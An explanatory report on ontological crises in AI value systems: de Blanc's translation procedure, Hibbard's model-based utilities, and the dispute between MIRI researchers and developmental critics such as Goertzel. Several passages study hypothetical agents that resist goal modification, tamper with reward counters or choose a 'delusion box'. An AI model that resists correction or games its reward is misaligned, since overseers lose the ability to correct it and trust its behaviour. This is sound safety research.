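# When a new world model unsettles an AI's goals: a problem shared by MIRI researchers and their developmental critics

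## Goals, world models and the two camps

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, an ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a new model of the world in which its old goal is not well defined. People go through something similar. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site where several of the writers in this dispute published, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Motives that rested on the old view of life stop making sense, and the person has to rebuild their preferences around the new view. For an AI the difficulty is more literal, because its programmers may have written its goal as a formula over the contents of one particular model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) stated the problem formally and proposed a first way to repair the goal.

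Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California wanted an AI's goals to stay the same as its understanding improved, and looked for mathematics that would make this possible. Another group, working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning machines that could do any intellectual task a person can), thought that a mind's goals grow with its understanding and that a permanently fixed goal is unrealistic or undesirable. This report calls the second group "developmental critics".

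### The basic terms

An agent's world model, or ontology, is the set of objects, states and laws it uses to represent its surroundings and predict what its actions will do. For example, an agent that keeps a room warm might represent the room, the heater, the window and the weather outside, and predict how warm the air will be if it turns the heater on or leaves it off. An ordinary thermostat does the same job without a world model, using a strip of metal that bends in the cold and closes a switch.

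A utility function is a rule that gives each possible state or outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as it can. Let a warm room at six o'clock count as 1 and a cold room as 0. Suppose the model puts the chance of a warm room at 0.95 with the heater on and at 0.3 with the heater off. The expected utilities are then 0.95 and 0.3, and the agent turns the heater on. In general it picks the action *a* with the highest value of

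EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · U(*s*),

where the sum runs over every state *s* in the model. The world model supplies the list of states and the probabilities P, and the utility function U supplies a number for each entry on the list. So U depends on the list. If the agent learns some physics, and its new model contains only molecules with positions and speeds, then "warm room" is no longer an entry and U assigns no number to anything in the new model. Here the repair is easy, since physicists know that the temperature of air is a matter of how fast its molecules move on average. The trouble starts with goals for which nobody has such a rule.

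The warm room is this agent's final goal, which means the agent pursues it for its own sake. Keeping the fuel tank full is only a means to that goal, and the agent will drop it once someone installs an electric heater. Nobody in the dispute objects to an agent changing its means in this way.

It also matters that the goal concerns the room and not the thermometer. An agent built to maximise the thermometer's reading could hold a candle under the sensor and let the room freeze. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, Steve Omohundro (2009) made the point with a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its utility function rewards a high count, the robot can simply increase the number without playing chess. That shortcut gains it nothing if the function rewards games actually won. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from MIRI's predecessor,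 accordingly sets reward-maximising agents aside and assumes a utility function over states of affairs in the world. But the agent knows states of affairs only through its model, so changes in the model can unsettle a goal about the room in a way that they can't unsettle a goal about the thermometer reading.

The assumption that an advanced AI would have a utility function comes from economics. Omohundro relied on the expected utility theorem, which says that an agent is open to exploitation if it does not behave as if it were maximising some utility function. For example, a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by his own standards. Omohundro thought a self-improving AI would look for weaknesses like this in itself and remove them. However, the philosopher Nick Bostrom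 (2012) remarked in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with a related weakness, incoherent beliefs about probabilities, loses little by leaving it alone if it expects to meet no clever bookmaker. The developmental critics go much further and doubt that utility functions describe real minds well, so the two sides may have different kinds of agent in mind even when they seem to be discussing the same one.

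### Two claims about goals and intelligence

The later argument depends on two general claims, both found in Bostrom's paper. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have almost any final goal at any level of intelligence. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and such skill can serve any end. A very intelligent machine could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom adds that the thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts, since an agent might be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

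Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He wrote that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes several planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. He also declined to argue that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense". His thesis is about which combinations of the two can exist. It leaves open what happens to a particular agent's goals as that agent becomes more intelligent, which is the question the developmental critics care about.

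The second claim, goal-content integrity, does concern an agent over time. It is that most agents have reason to keep their present final goals, because a later self with other goals would not achieve them. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had already argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Suppose someone offers the heating agent a software update that would make it keep the room cold. The agent evaluates the update as it evaluates any other action, by predicting the results and scoring them with its current utility function. It predicts that the updated agent would open windows and make the room cold, which scores 0, so it refuses the update. This preference for keeping the goal follows from having it, and doesn't require the agent to be fond of the goal or afraid of change.

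Bostrom restricted the argument to final goals and listed circumstances in which an agent might change even those. It might adopt a new goal to make its promises credible to others, or because others have preferences about what it wants. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete a part of its utility function that takes more storage than its likely value justifies. In a one-sentence note to this last item, he added that an agent might also change its goal representation when its ontology changes, to carry the old representation over into the new ontology, citing de Blanc.

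The note touches a weak point in the case for stable goals. Bostrom speaks of a change in the *representation* of the goal, which suggests that the goal itself survives. This describes the heating agent well when it replaces "warm room" with a statement about the speed of molecules, but it assumes that the old goal has a counterpart in the new model. If the goal has no counterpart, or has several that would lead to different actions, an agent may have every reason to preserve its goal and still have no way of telling what would count as preserving it.

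### Who the two camps were

Eliezer Yudkowsky led the founding in 2000 of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was renamed MIRI in 2013. His central concern was what he called Friendly AI, a machine far more intelligent than people that would remain good for them. De Blanc wrote his 2011 paper at the institute, and Nate Soares, who joined after the name change, worked on the same problem. Bostrom was an ally but not a member. He and Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought arguments similar to Yudkowsky's to a far larger audience.

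The most prolific writer on the other side was Ben Goertzel, who founded the AGI conference series and led OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general intelligence. In a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he recalled that the Singularity Institute and his own company had jointly provided OpenCog's first funding in 2008. For a time he was the Singularity Institute's Director of Research, although by his own account he directed no research there apart from OpenCog. In the same essay he rejected what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably cause human extinction. At the time he counted Bostrom among those who did not accept the idea. In *Superintelligence*, a long review essay that shares its main title with Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) treated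 Bostrom as the idea's most polished advocate.

Goertzel took much of his alternative from David Weinbaum, who also writes as Weaver, and Viktoras Veitas, both of the Global Brain Institute at the Free University of Brussels (VUB). In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) criticised the usual definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in many environments, because it takes the goal as given. They described open-ended intelligence as a process of self-organisation with no predetermined goal to direct or limit it. In their account, such a process can produce an agent with definite goals.

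These people read one another and often appeared in the same venues. Omohundro gave his Memphis talk at a workshop attached to the first AGI conference, and Goertzel co-edited the proceedings that contain the accompanying paper. Goertzel and Bostrom helped organise a conference on the impacts of AGI at Oxford in 2012. Weinbaum presented open-ended intelligence at the AGI conference in Berlin in 2015, and Goertzel asked him afterwards what he thought of Bostrom. LessWrong, where many of Yudkowsky's readers gathered, published a debate between Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with the points on which they seemed to agree, including that humanity was on a risky course in general. Goertzel published his side of the argument mostly in the IEET's *Journal of Evolution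 and Technology*.

### Three questions in one dispute

The debate over changing goals conflates three questions: whether an AI's goals will change as it becomes more intelligent, whether the AI can prevent this, and whether the change would be bad.

The two camps disagree less about whether an AI's goals will change than their tone suggests. In his 2015 essay, Goertzel listed what he took to be the core tenets of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their two institutes. One was that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals, left free to modify itself, will probably end up pursuing something else, and Goertzel said he tended to agree. He admitted that his list was a little crude, so it is better evidence of his own beliefs than of MIRI's. The orthogonality thesis does not settle whether goals will change. Weinbaum told Goertzel that the thesis rests on a deeply flawed view of intelligence, because competence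 and goals develop together and determine each other. Armstrong could accept that this is how every mind so far has developed and still maintain that other combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

Goal-content integrity gives an agent a reason to prevent the change, but not the ability to do so. Goertzel doubted that the makers of an AI could guarantee its goals in advance, and one of his reasons in the 2010 essay resembles the ontological crisis. He argued that any proof that a real machine is safe depends on the physics of the day and may lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, likewise thought it unlikely that any method would guarantee friendliness, and looked for ways to improve the odds instead. MIRI hired mathematicians to work on the problem. In Goertzel's judgement,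 by 2015 they had proved interesting theorems that had no particular practical consequences yet.

Whether the change would be bad depends on whose standard applies, and from what date. Judged by an agent's current utility function, almost any different goal is a loss. Goertzel did not accept today's values as the final standard. In a later essay on the IEET website, he predicted that even cautious self-improvement, by people or machines, would lead to radically different values. He wrote that this did not worry him, because he expected current human values to look obsolete in a thousand years with or without AGI. Anyone who calls such a change "value drift" has already judged it, because the term means a change in what an agent pursues that neither its makers nor its earlier self would have endorsed.

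People who expect an AI's goals to change, and think nobody can stop it, may still disagree about whether to welcome the change or regard it as a catastrophe. Both sides face the same problem. An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, and an agent that keeps learning may replace that model with a better one. The old goal may then no longer determine which outcomes the agent should pursue, and something other than the old goal as written has to settle what it pursues next.

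## How a better world model leaves a goal undefined, and de Blanc's translation procedure

In de Blanc's account, a programmer builds a world model that she understands and assigns a utility to each of its states. When the agent replaces that model with one that predicts better, it can still work out the results of its actions, but the new model's states have no utilities to compare. The agent cannot plan towards its goal until they are assigned.

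Two simple precautions do not help much. The programmer could forbid the agent to change its model, but de Blanc notes that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. She could instead wait for the new model and reassign the utilities by hand, but she would have to understand the model first, and a model learned by a machine may make no sense to her. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard (2015), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expected this problem with any advanced AI. He imagined a company whose server talks with all its customers every day and learns how billions of people influence one another. Asking a person to understand the resulting model, he wrote, would be like asking them to take the square root of a billion-digit number in their head.

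### How the old goal fails

De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmer writes the goal in terms of the movement of atoms, since that determines temperature in her model. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear among the basic things. Quantum theory has its own definition of temperature, in terms of energy and entropy, but the utility function is written in terms of atomic motion. The two are no longer equivalent, because the atoms of a crystal keep moving even near absolute zero. An agent that carried over "temperature" would therefore judge a very cold crystal differently from one that carried over "atomic motion", though each would have kept part of the original goal.

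Some changes of model leave a goal well defined. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a master's thesis in philosophy at the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu (2016) argued that several problems of very different difficulty share one name. In the easy ones, a bridge law links a term in the old theory to a term in the new one. The molecular theory of heat supplies such a law, so the heating agent's goal of a warm room survives when it learns about molecules.

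Sometimes a goal refers to something that turns out not to exist. Pärnpuu imagines a medieval inventor who believes that witches cause disease and builds a machine to end disease by killing witches. Once the machine has learned enough medicine, its model contains bacteria and viruses but no witches, and no bridge law connects them. The machine can still fight disease, because killing witches was only a means to that end. If killing witches had been its final goal, it would have no other goal to pursue.

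In other cases, one concept in the old model corresponds to two in the new one. Pärnpuu mentions that an agent moving from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's has to reinterpret mass. Relativity offers two candidates: an object's rest mass, which is the same for every observer, and its relativistic mass, which grows with its speed. An agent with the goal of increasing the mass of a stockpile could add material to it or make the existing material move faster, depending on which kind of mass it takes the goal to mean. A split does no harm if the agent can value all the parts alike. For example, pain corresponds to different patterns of brain activity in different people, and an agent that wants to relieve pain should count them all.

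A richer model may also contain states to which nobody assigned a utility. Pärnpuu gives the example of a medical agent that defines a human being as an organism with certain DNA and certain bodily measurements. This definition works until people replace limbs and add computer chips to their brains, when a patient who is partly machine may fare badly in surgery. De Blanc describes the same difficulty in general terms near the end of his paper. A programmer might specify one large model but give utilities for only some of its states, and the agent would then have to extend the utility function to the rest.

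An agent may keep acting after its goal is damaged. Pärnpuu reproduces Armstrong's ranking of possible outcomes of an ontological crisis. Armstrong saw no danger if the world becomes incomprehensible to the agent, and little if its scrambled utility function depends only on things it cannot influence. He thought the worst case was a utility function that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would struggle to detect the change. A crude repair may therefore be more dangerous than a goal that has plainly stopped working.

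### Tying the goal to the sensors

The agent could avoid the crisis if its utility function referred only to its percepts, the signals from its sensors, because the set of possible signals stays the same even if its ideas about what causes them change completely. De Blanc's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. The reward is a number it receives along with its other observations. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could finish the calculation, but its goal has a definite value whatever it comes to believe about the world.

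De Blanc found this unsatisfactory. People who build an agent care about the changes it makes to its environment, he argued, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The agent may also try to manipulate whatever produces the signal. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalized this difference, the same one as between the room and the thermometer, in the year of de Blanc's paper. In the account Hibbard (2011) gives in *Model-based Utility Functions*, they imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. Let *P* be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it can earn without using the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least *P*, because it yields the full reward if it exists. Not using it is worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*).

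Suppose honest work earns 0.8. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of the box expects at least 0.9 from using it and at most 0.82 from refusing, so it deludes itself. With these numbers, it will certainly choose the box once *P* exceeds five sixths, and it can bring *P* as close to 1 as it likes by exploring the environment. Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion for agents that want to reach a goal defined by their observations and agents that want to predict their next observation. Hibbard cautions that their arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

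Percepts are also an impermanent foundation for a goal, because they change when the sensors do, and a machine that can improve its world model may well receive a better camera. De Blanc's method assumes fixed sensors too, and he lists their replacement among the problems he leaves to others.

### Tying the goal to a learned model

Hibbard's answer to the delusion box was to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the states of that model. In symbols, if *h* is the history, *q* the most probable model given that history, and *z* a possible sequence of hidden states in the model, then

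*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) · *u*_q(*h*, *z*),

where the sum runs over every *z*. The agent scores what it thinks is happening outside, and its observations matter as evidence about that.

Hibbard showed with two small examples that such an agent has a reason not to tamper with its sensors. In the simpler example, the agent can directly observe a variable that keeps its value, true or false, for four time steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it uses a delusion box to overwrite what it sees, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. Hibbard acknowledges that in a fully predictable environment, an agent that had already learned an accurate model would lose nothing by no longer looking.

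This brings back the ontological crisis. Programmers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they cannot refer to parts of the model directly. Hibbard has them write specifications, such as a name, a description and some photographs of John Smith, which the agent later matches to structures in what it has learned. He admits that the specifications "may fail to match any structures", as with the vanished witches, or may match several, as with the divided mass, and that the match may change as the agent goes on learning. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears.

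Hibbard was nevertheless optimistic about agents that act in the physical world, because he thought their designers would know enough about it to write specifications flexible enough to find their targets. He did not discuss how specifications would be matched to targets, and assumed that the utility function included algorithms for it. Those algorithms would have to solve the problem that MIRI researchers later called ontology identification. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) conceded that the approach needs an accurate model, but replied that agents with inaccurate models have simpler problems. For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair reply about errors, but an ontological crisis comes from a model that has become more accurate.

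### Whether the agent would ever abandon its ontology

In an online discussion of ontological crises, one commenter objected that some agents can never have one. Such an agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all the worlds it considers possible, and its utility function covers all of those worlds. Evidence can shift probability among these worlds but cannot give any to a world outside the prior. If every world in the prior consists of classical atoms, the agent will always believe in classical atoms, and a utility function over atoms will always return a number.

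According to the commenter, if this agent meets evidence for a different physics and its list of worlds is too narrow, it becomes more and more confused. If the list is rich enough, it explains the new observations in terms of the old physics. It might conclude, for instance, that somewhere a computer made of classical atoms is simulating a quantum world and feeding the results to its sensors. Pärnpuu reports a similar prediction by Yudkowsky about a machine that aims to make diamonds and models the universe as made of atoms. On discovering subatomic particles, it would probably assume that the world is still made of atoms and that the particles are an illusion in its input. It would then try to do well in other possible worlds, where the atoms are real.

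The objection is right about the mathematics, and it shows that de Blanc's crisis depends on a particular design, in which the agent discards one model and adopts another. But it does not make the goal safe. The heating agent in this condition still has a well-defined utility function, but it places no value on the room, because in its model the atoms worth arranging are in the imagined computer. The commenter agreed, and added that a utility function written by people might no longer correspond with reality in the way they intended. This problem would also be harder to notice, because the agent goes on calculating and acting normally, whereas a utility function with no values for the agent's new states is an obvious fault that its makers can look for.

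De Blanc's plan for practical use resembles the commenter's agent more than the objection suggests. He expected a real agent to have a probability distribution over many ontologies. The programmer would write a utility function for one of them, and an automatic procedure would translate it to all the others before the agent started running. Such an agent would face no crisis while running, as long as the model it settles on is one its makers included. It still needs the translation, and to study that step de Blanc reduced the problem to two ontologies, an old one, O₀, and a new one, O₁.

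### The translation map

De Blanc considered only finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each time step, such a model takes in a motor symbol (the agent's action), moves to a hidden state, and outputs a sensor symbol (the agent's observation). The next state depends on the action and the previous state, and the observation depends on the current state. Both may involve chance.

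Two kinds of matrix describe the whole model. Each action *x* has a transition matrix T^x, with one column for each present state and one row for each next state. If the entry in row 3, column 2 of the matrix for "right" is 1, then moving right from state 2 always leads to state 3. A single sensor matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. T₀ and A₀ describe the old ontology, and T₁ and A₁ describe the new one.

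The translation map φ runs from the new states to the old. This may seem backwards, since the aim is to carry a goal from the old model to the new, but it is the convenient direction. To score a new state, the agent asks which old state it corresponds to and looks up the utility there. In mathematical notation the new utility function is U∘φ, which means "apply φ, then U". De Blanc lets φ answer with probabilities when there is no single counterpart, so that the utility of a new state *s′* is an average over the old states *s*:

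U′(*s′*) = Σ φ(*s* | *s′*) · U(*s*).

De Blanc set three requirements for the map φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match each state with its counterpart. If they have nearly the same structure, φ should be nearly a perfect matching. The procedure relies mostly on the last requirement, which de Blanc justified by saying that both ontologies model the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other. This is plausible for two models of a corridor but less obvious for Newton's and Einstein's theories, which Pärnpuu, following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, cites as a pair that both explain the motion of the planets but use concepts with no logical relation to each other.

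To measure how good a matching is, de Blanc introduced a second map from the old states to the new. He called it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. To predict what an action will do in the new model, the agent can translate its present state into the old model with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. If the maps are good, this prediction will be close to the one computed directly from the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also agree.

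The distance between a true prediction P and an approximate one Q is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when they agree and grows as Q gives less probability to what P expects. De Blanc added up the divergences for every column of each matrix, and chose φ and φ⁻¹ to make the total as small as possible. His printed formula contains a slip in the two sensor terms. It compares A₁ with φ⁻¹A₀φ, but in his own example φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀ has three rows, so the multiplication is impossible. His prose compares A₁ with A₀φ, and A₀ with A₁φ⁻¹, and these do fit. With that correction the quantity to minimise is

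Σ [ D(T₁^x ‖ φ⁻¹T₀^xφ) + D(T₀^x ‖ φT₁^xφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where the sum runs over the actions *x*. The utility function U appears nowhere in it. The procedure finds the same map whatever the agent wants, and applies the goal only afterwards.

### Four cells become five

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, but stays put if it tries to move past either end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

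De Blanc thought that the agent should still go to the right end. With some stretching one might argue for the cell before the last, since the corridor is longer than expected, and he considered any other answer counterintuitive. He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which means starting from random values and making small changes as long as they improve the score. The program found several local optima, where no small change helps although a better solution may exist elsewhere. De Blanc reported the best result of ten runs. Its φ has a row for each old cell and a column for each new one:

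| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each new end cell corresponds to the old end cell on the same side, each cell next to an end corresponds to the old cell in that position, and the new middle cell is divided almost equally between the two old middle cells. The goal "right end" is the row of utilities (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying it by φ gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent should go to the new right end, as de Blanc hoped.

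This test is easy, however, because the agent's sensors detect the right end directly in both the old model and the new one. A goal defined purely by percepts, such as "see the right-end signal", would have given the same answer without any translation, and de Blanc had rejected goals of that kind. The method is useful only for goals that the sensors cannot identify.

De Blanc did not try such a goal, but we can translate one with his matrix. If the agent's goal had been to be in the second cell, (0, 1, 0, 0), it would translate to the second row of the table, (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The new second cell has a value of 1 and the new middle cell about a half, although the old goal gave every cell either 0 or 1.

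The half value changes what the agent does. The agent can stand still only at the ends, so if it wants to be in the second cell, it has to keep stepping out and back. Suppose it collects utility after every move. In the old model, it would average 0.5 whether it stepped out to the left or to the right. After the translation, stepping left still averages 0.5, but stepping right averages about 0.75 because the middle cell now has half value. The translation has given the agent a preference for stepping right, where before it was indifferent.

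The number comes from requiring the translated model to predict well. If φ treated the new middle cell as simply the old second cell, the translated model would predict that one step left leads to the left end. In the new model, that step leads to the second cell. Unless φ⁻¹ also mapped the left end to a mixture of cells, the translated model would give the true outcome zero probability, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence would be infinite. Treating the middle cell as simply the old third cell causes the same problem for a step to the right. A mixture of the two keeps the divergence finite in both cases.

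This reasoning doesn't take into account what the programmer wanted. Perhaps she chose the second cell because a charging socket was next to the left end. Then the new second cell should count 1 and the middle cell nothing. Or perhaps she cared about a stretch of floor, and the old model divided the corridor into four equal parts where the new one divides it into five. Half of the new middle cell then lies inside the old second cell, so a value of one half is about right for it, but the new second cell should get only three quarters. The old utility function fits both motives equally well, because they give the same values in the old model.

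The probability 0.503 in φ measures how useful it is, for prediction, to treat the middle cell as the old second cell. U∘φ, however, uses it as if it were the chance that the agent is in the second cell. Averaging the utilities of the second and third cells would be reasonable if the agent were unsure which of the two it was in, but it knows exactly where it is.

De Blanc checked the result by translating in both directions to see how much information survived. He described both round trips, φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ, as close to the identity matrix, which would mean that almost nothing is lost. This is roughly true starting from the old model. The middle cells return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85, and the printed probability of 0.137 for going from the third cell to the left end must be a misprint, because multiplying his two matrices gives 0.001. Starting from the new model, it is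 true at the ends, but the middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276. It is more likely to come back as each of its neighbours, with probabilities of 0.360 and 0.355. Some loss is unavoidable, since five distinct states cannot all be recovered after being translated into four, but it falls mainly on the new state, where the agent most needs guidance.

Pärnpuu varied the corridor to show how the surroundings can create a similar doubt. In his version the agent can still move only left and right along a row of four cells, but it now sees that its row is one of several in a grid and that the row above has a fifth cell. Pärnpuu remarks that it is not obvious what the agent would do. It can reach the end of its own row but not the rightmost cell in the world. De Blanc's map would presumably send the agent to the end of its own row, because the cells in that row behave just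 as the old ones did. That is sensible if the programmer wanted the agent at the end of its track, but wrong if she meant the edge of the world.

### The limits of the method

De Blanc called his procedure ad hoc and presented it as a first step on ontological crises rather than a final answer. The method applies only to finite state models and becomes computationally intractable when they are large. It requires the old and new models to have the same sensors and motors. He left open how to handle time steps of different sizes, continuous models, and large models with internal structure. His opening example falls outside these limits, because a region of space full of atoms is very different from a row of five cells. He also suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their own ontologies change.

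The requirement that labels should not matter creates a further limit. Suppose an agent wants the original of a painting to hang in the left-hand room and a perfect copy in the right. If the agent cannot tell the two paintings apart through any sensor or action, then in the old model the state with the original on the left behaves the same as the state with the original on the right. Any map that matches the new states with the old therefore has a counterpart that swaps these two states. De Blanc's criterion gives both maps the same score because it does not take into account the agent's goal, which does distinguish the original from the copy. Which map the agent ends up with depends on where the hill-climbing started.

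A reply to the paper on a discussion forum raised two objections, which its writer called a small quibble and a big one. The small one was that the agent shouldn't need to construct φ, because evidence strong enough to make a scientist change theories usually shows how the theories are connected. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for adding velocities and for turning accelerations into new velocities. This describes physics well, since a new theory there has to explain why the old one worked. But an agent that learns its model by statistical methods may get better predictions without such an explanation, and would then still need something like de Blanc's search.

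The main objection was that U∘φ is a utility function of the right form but probably not the one the agent wants. Suppose a line has positions 0 to 9, where higher is better, and a new model divides each position into ten. If φ simply drops the last digit, positions 30 to 39 all have utility 3, and utility jumps to 4 at position 40. An agent at 31 would gain nothing by moving to 38, even though its goal was to get as far along the line as possible. A smooth function that rises with every step seems closer to the original goal.

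Another commenter pointed out that de Blanc's φ gives probabilities, so the translated utility can change gradually. The corridor example partly supports this. If the four old cells are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones are worth 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3. The values rise throughout, but in steps of about 1, ½, ½ and 1, whereas someone who wanted steady progress along the corridor would have expected equal steps of 0.75.

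The reply proposed choosing among the possible functions by giving the agent "meta-preferences", or preferences about utility functions. These might favour functions that are smooth, respect the model's symmetries, or can be calculated by a short computer program. Even this would leave some choices open. A robot might be cautious about a resource it has always known, preferring a certain gain to an even chance of twice as much, and then discover a second resource. Its old goal does not specify how cautious to be with the new one. According to the reply, there was no predetermined right answer, and designers who did not consider such cases in advance risked building a robot that behaved unexpectedly.

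## MIRI's attempts to make a goal refer to the world instead of a model

De Blanc's procedure compared one model with another and brought in the goal only at the end. In other work, researchers at the institute started from the goal and asked how it could refer to something outside every model the agent might hold. Yudkowsky had proposed a version of this idea before de Blanc's paper, in *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document from 2001 on designing benevolent machines.

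### Goals as hypotheses

Yudkowsky considered an AI that takes its highest goals, or "supergoals", to be correct by definition. Such an AI would resist any change to them, even if one was a mistake, by the same reasoning that Omohundro later applied to utility functions. But it would abandon an action once it learned that the action no longer led to a goal. Yudkowsky wanted supergoals to be open to correction in the same way. He proposed that the AI treat its stated goal as a hypothesis about what the goal really is, an approach he called external reference semantics.

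Yudkowsky used "Friendliness" as an example and described three ways an AI might understand it. The AI might try to achieve whatever its memory holds under the label "Friendliness", in which case it can succeed by storing something easier there. It might try to achieve the present description of Friendliness. It then gains nothing by changing its memory, but it will also try to stop its programmers from changing the description. Or it might try to achieve something external that the description only approximates. Yudkowsky compared this with the AI's concept of the sky, which the AI can edit to make the colour "green" without changing the sky itself.

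On the third understanding, what the programmers say is evidence. In Yudkowsky's worked example, the AI is 90 per cent sure that some action is Friendly. It expects the programmers to approve a Friendly action 80 per cent of the time, and to approve an unFriendly one by mistake 1 per cent of the time. If they approve, Bayes's rule gives a new probability of

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9986.

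If the programmers object, the probability falls to about 0.001. Even their silence raises it slightly, to about 0.95, because they are more likely to speak up about something bad.

Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. By Yudkowsky's calculation, a plan with a 90 per cent chance of meeting the current description has an 81 per cent chance of meeting the real target if the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right. This doubt usually makes no difference to the AI's choice, since it affects all plans alike. But if a plan cuts the AI off from its programmers, the AI also loses the chance to correct the description, so it has a reason to avoid that plan.

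Yudkowsky warned that calling a number a probability does not make it one. If a programmer attached a number to each goal and let certain events raise or lower it, the system would behave as if it had several goals of different strengths, and its real goal would probably be whichever events adjust the numbers. The numbers can be probabilities only if the hypotheses are about something. Hypotheses about the sky easily meet this condition. For Friendliness, Yudkowsky hoped that human moral reasoning, with its errors removed, would converge on one answer or come close enough.

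If there is such a target, an AI that changes its description of the goal has learned more about the same thing, much as an astronomer who revises the distance to a star is still talking about that star. Yudkowsky also allowed for what he called a philosophical crisis, in which the AI learns something that undermines much of its goal system at once, for example that its programmers lied to it. Its trust in them is especially vulnerable because it first believed they knew about Friendliness on their word alone. He stipulated that the AI is right in such a crisis, meaning that a sane person who checked its reasoning would find no errors. So even in 2001 he accepted that a discovery could properly overturn most of what an AI's makers had told it about its goal. However, external reference gives the AI no guidance if it discovers that nothing fits the description.

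### Ontology identification as a research problem

By 2014 MIRI researchers were asking narrower, mathematical questions. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the institute's technical agenda, which sought exact statements of problems even where no computer could run the ideal solution. Soares and Fallenstein followed the example of Claude Shannon, who in 1950 described ideal chess play as a search through the tree of possible games. Nobody can build the whole tree, but the description makes clear what a practical chess program approximates.

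MIRI researchers wanted a general measure of how well an agent would do if someone ran it in the real world. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's existing measure scores agents by the rewards they receive through their observations, so an agent that seizes control of its own inputs can score very well. A better measure would score what happens in the environment. But this branch of mathematics represents an environment as a computer program and a record of its interactions with the agent, while human goals concern things like money or flourishing people. Even an exact physical goal, such as an amount of diamond, refers to atoms, which the program does not list.

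Soares and Fallenstein called the missing step ontology identification. The problem is how to find the ontology in which a goal is stated within a world model, and which kinds of model make this possible. It is broader than de Blanc's problem, because an agent that never changes its model can still face it if the first model it learned differs from the one its programmers had in mind.

The question assumes that the goal's ontology can be found somewhere in the model. Soares and Fallenstein knew that the ontology might not fit the model well. They wrote that locating atoms in a program with the help of an atomic model of physics is a different problem from locating them in a program that models quantum physics.

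### An AI that makes diamond

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed the test case of specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given an impossibly large computer. He chose diamond because it is clearly defined as carbon atoms, each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. If nobody can solve the problem for diamond, there is little hope of solving it for anything as complicated as human welfare.

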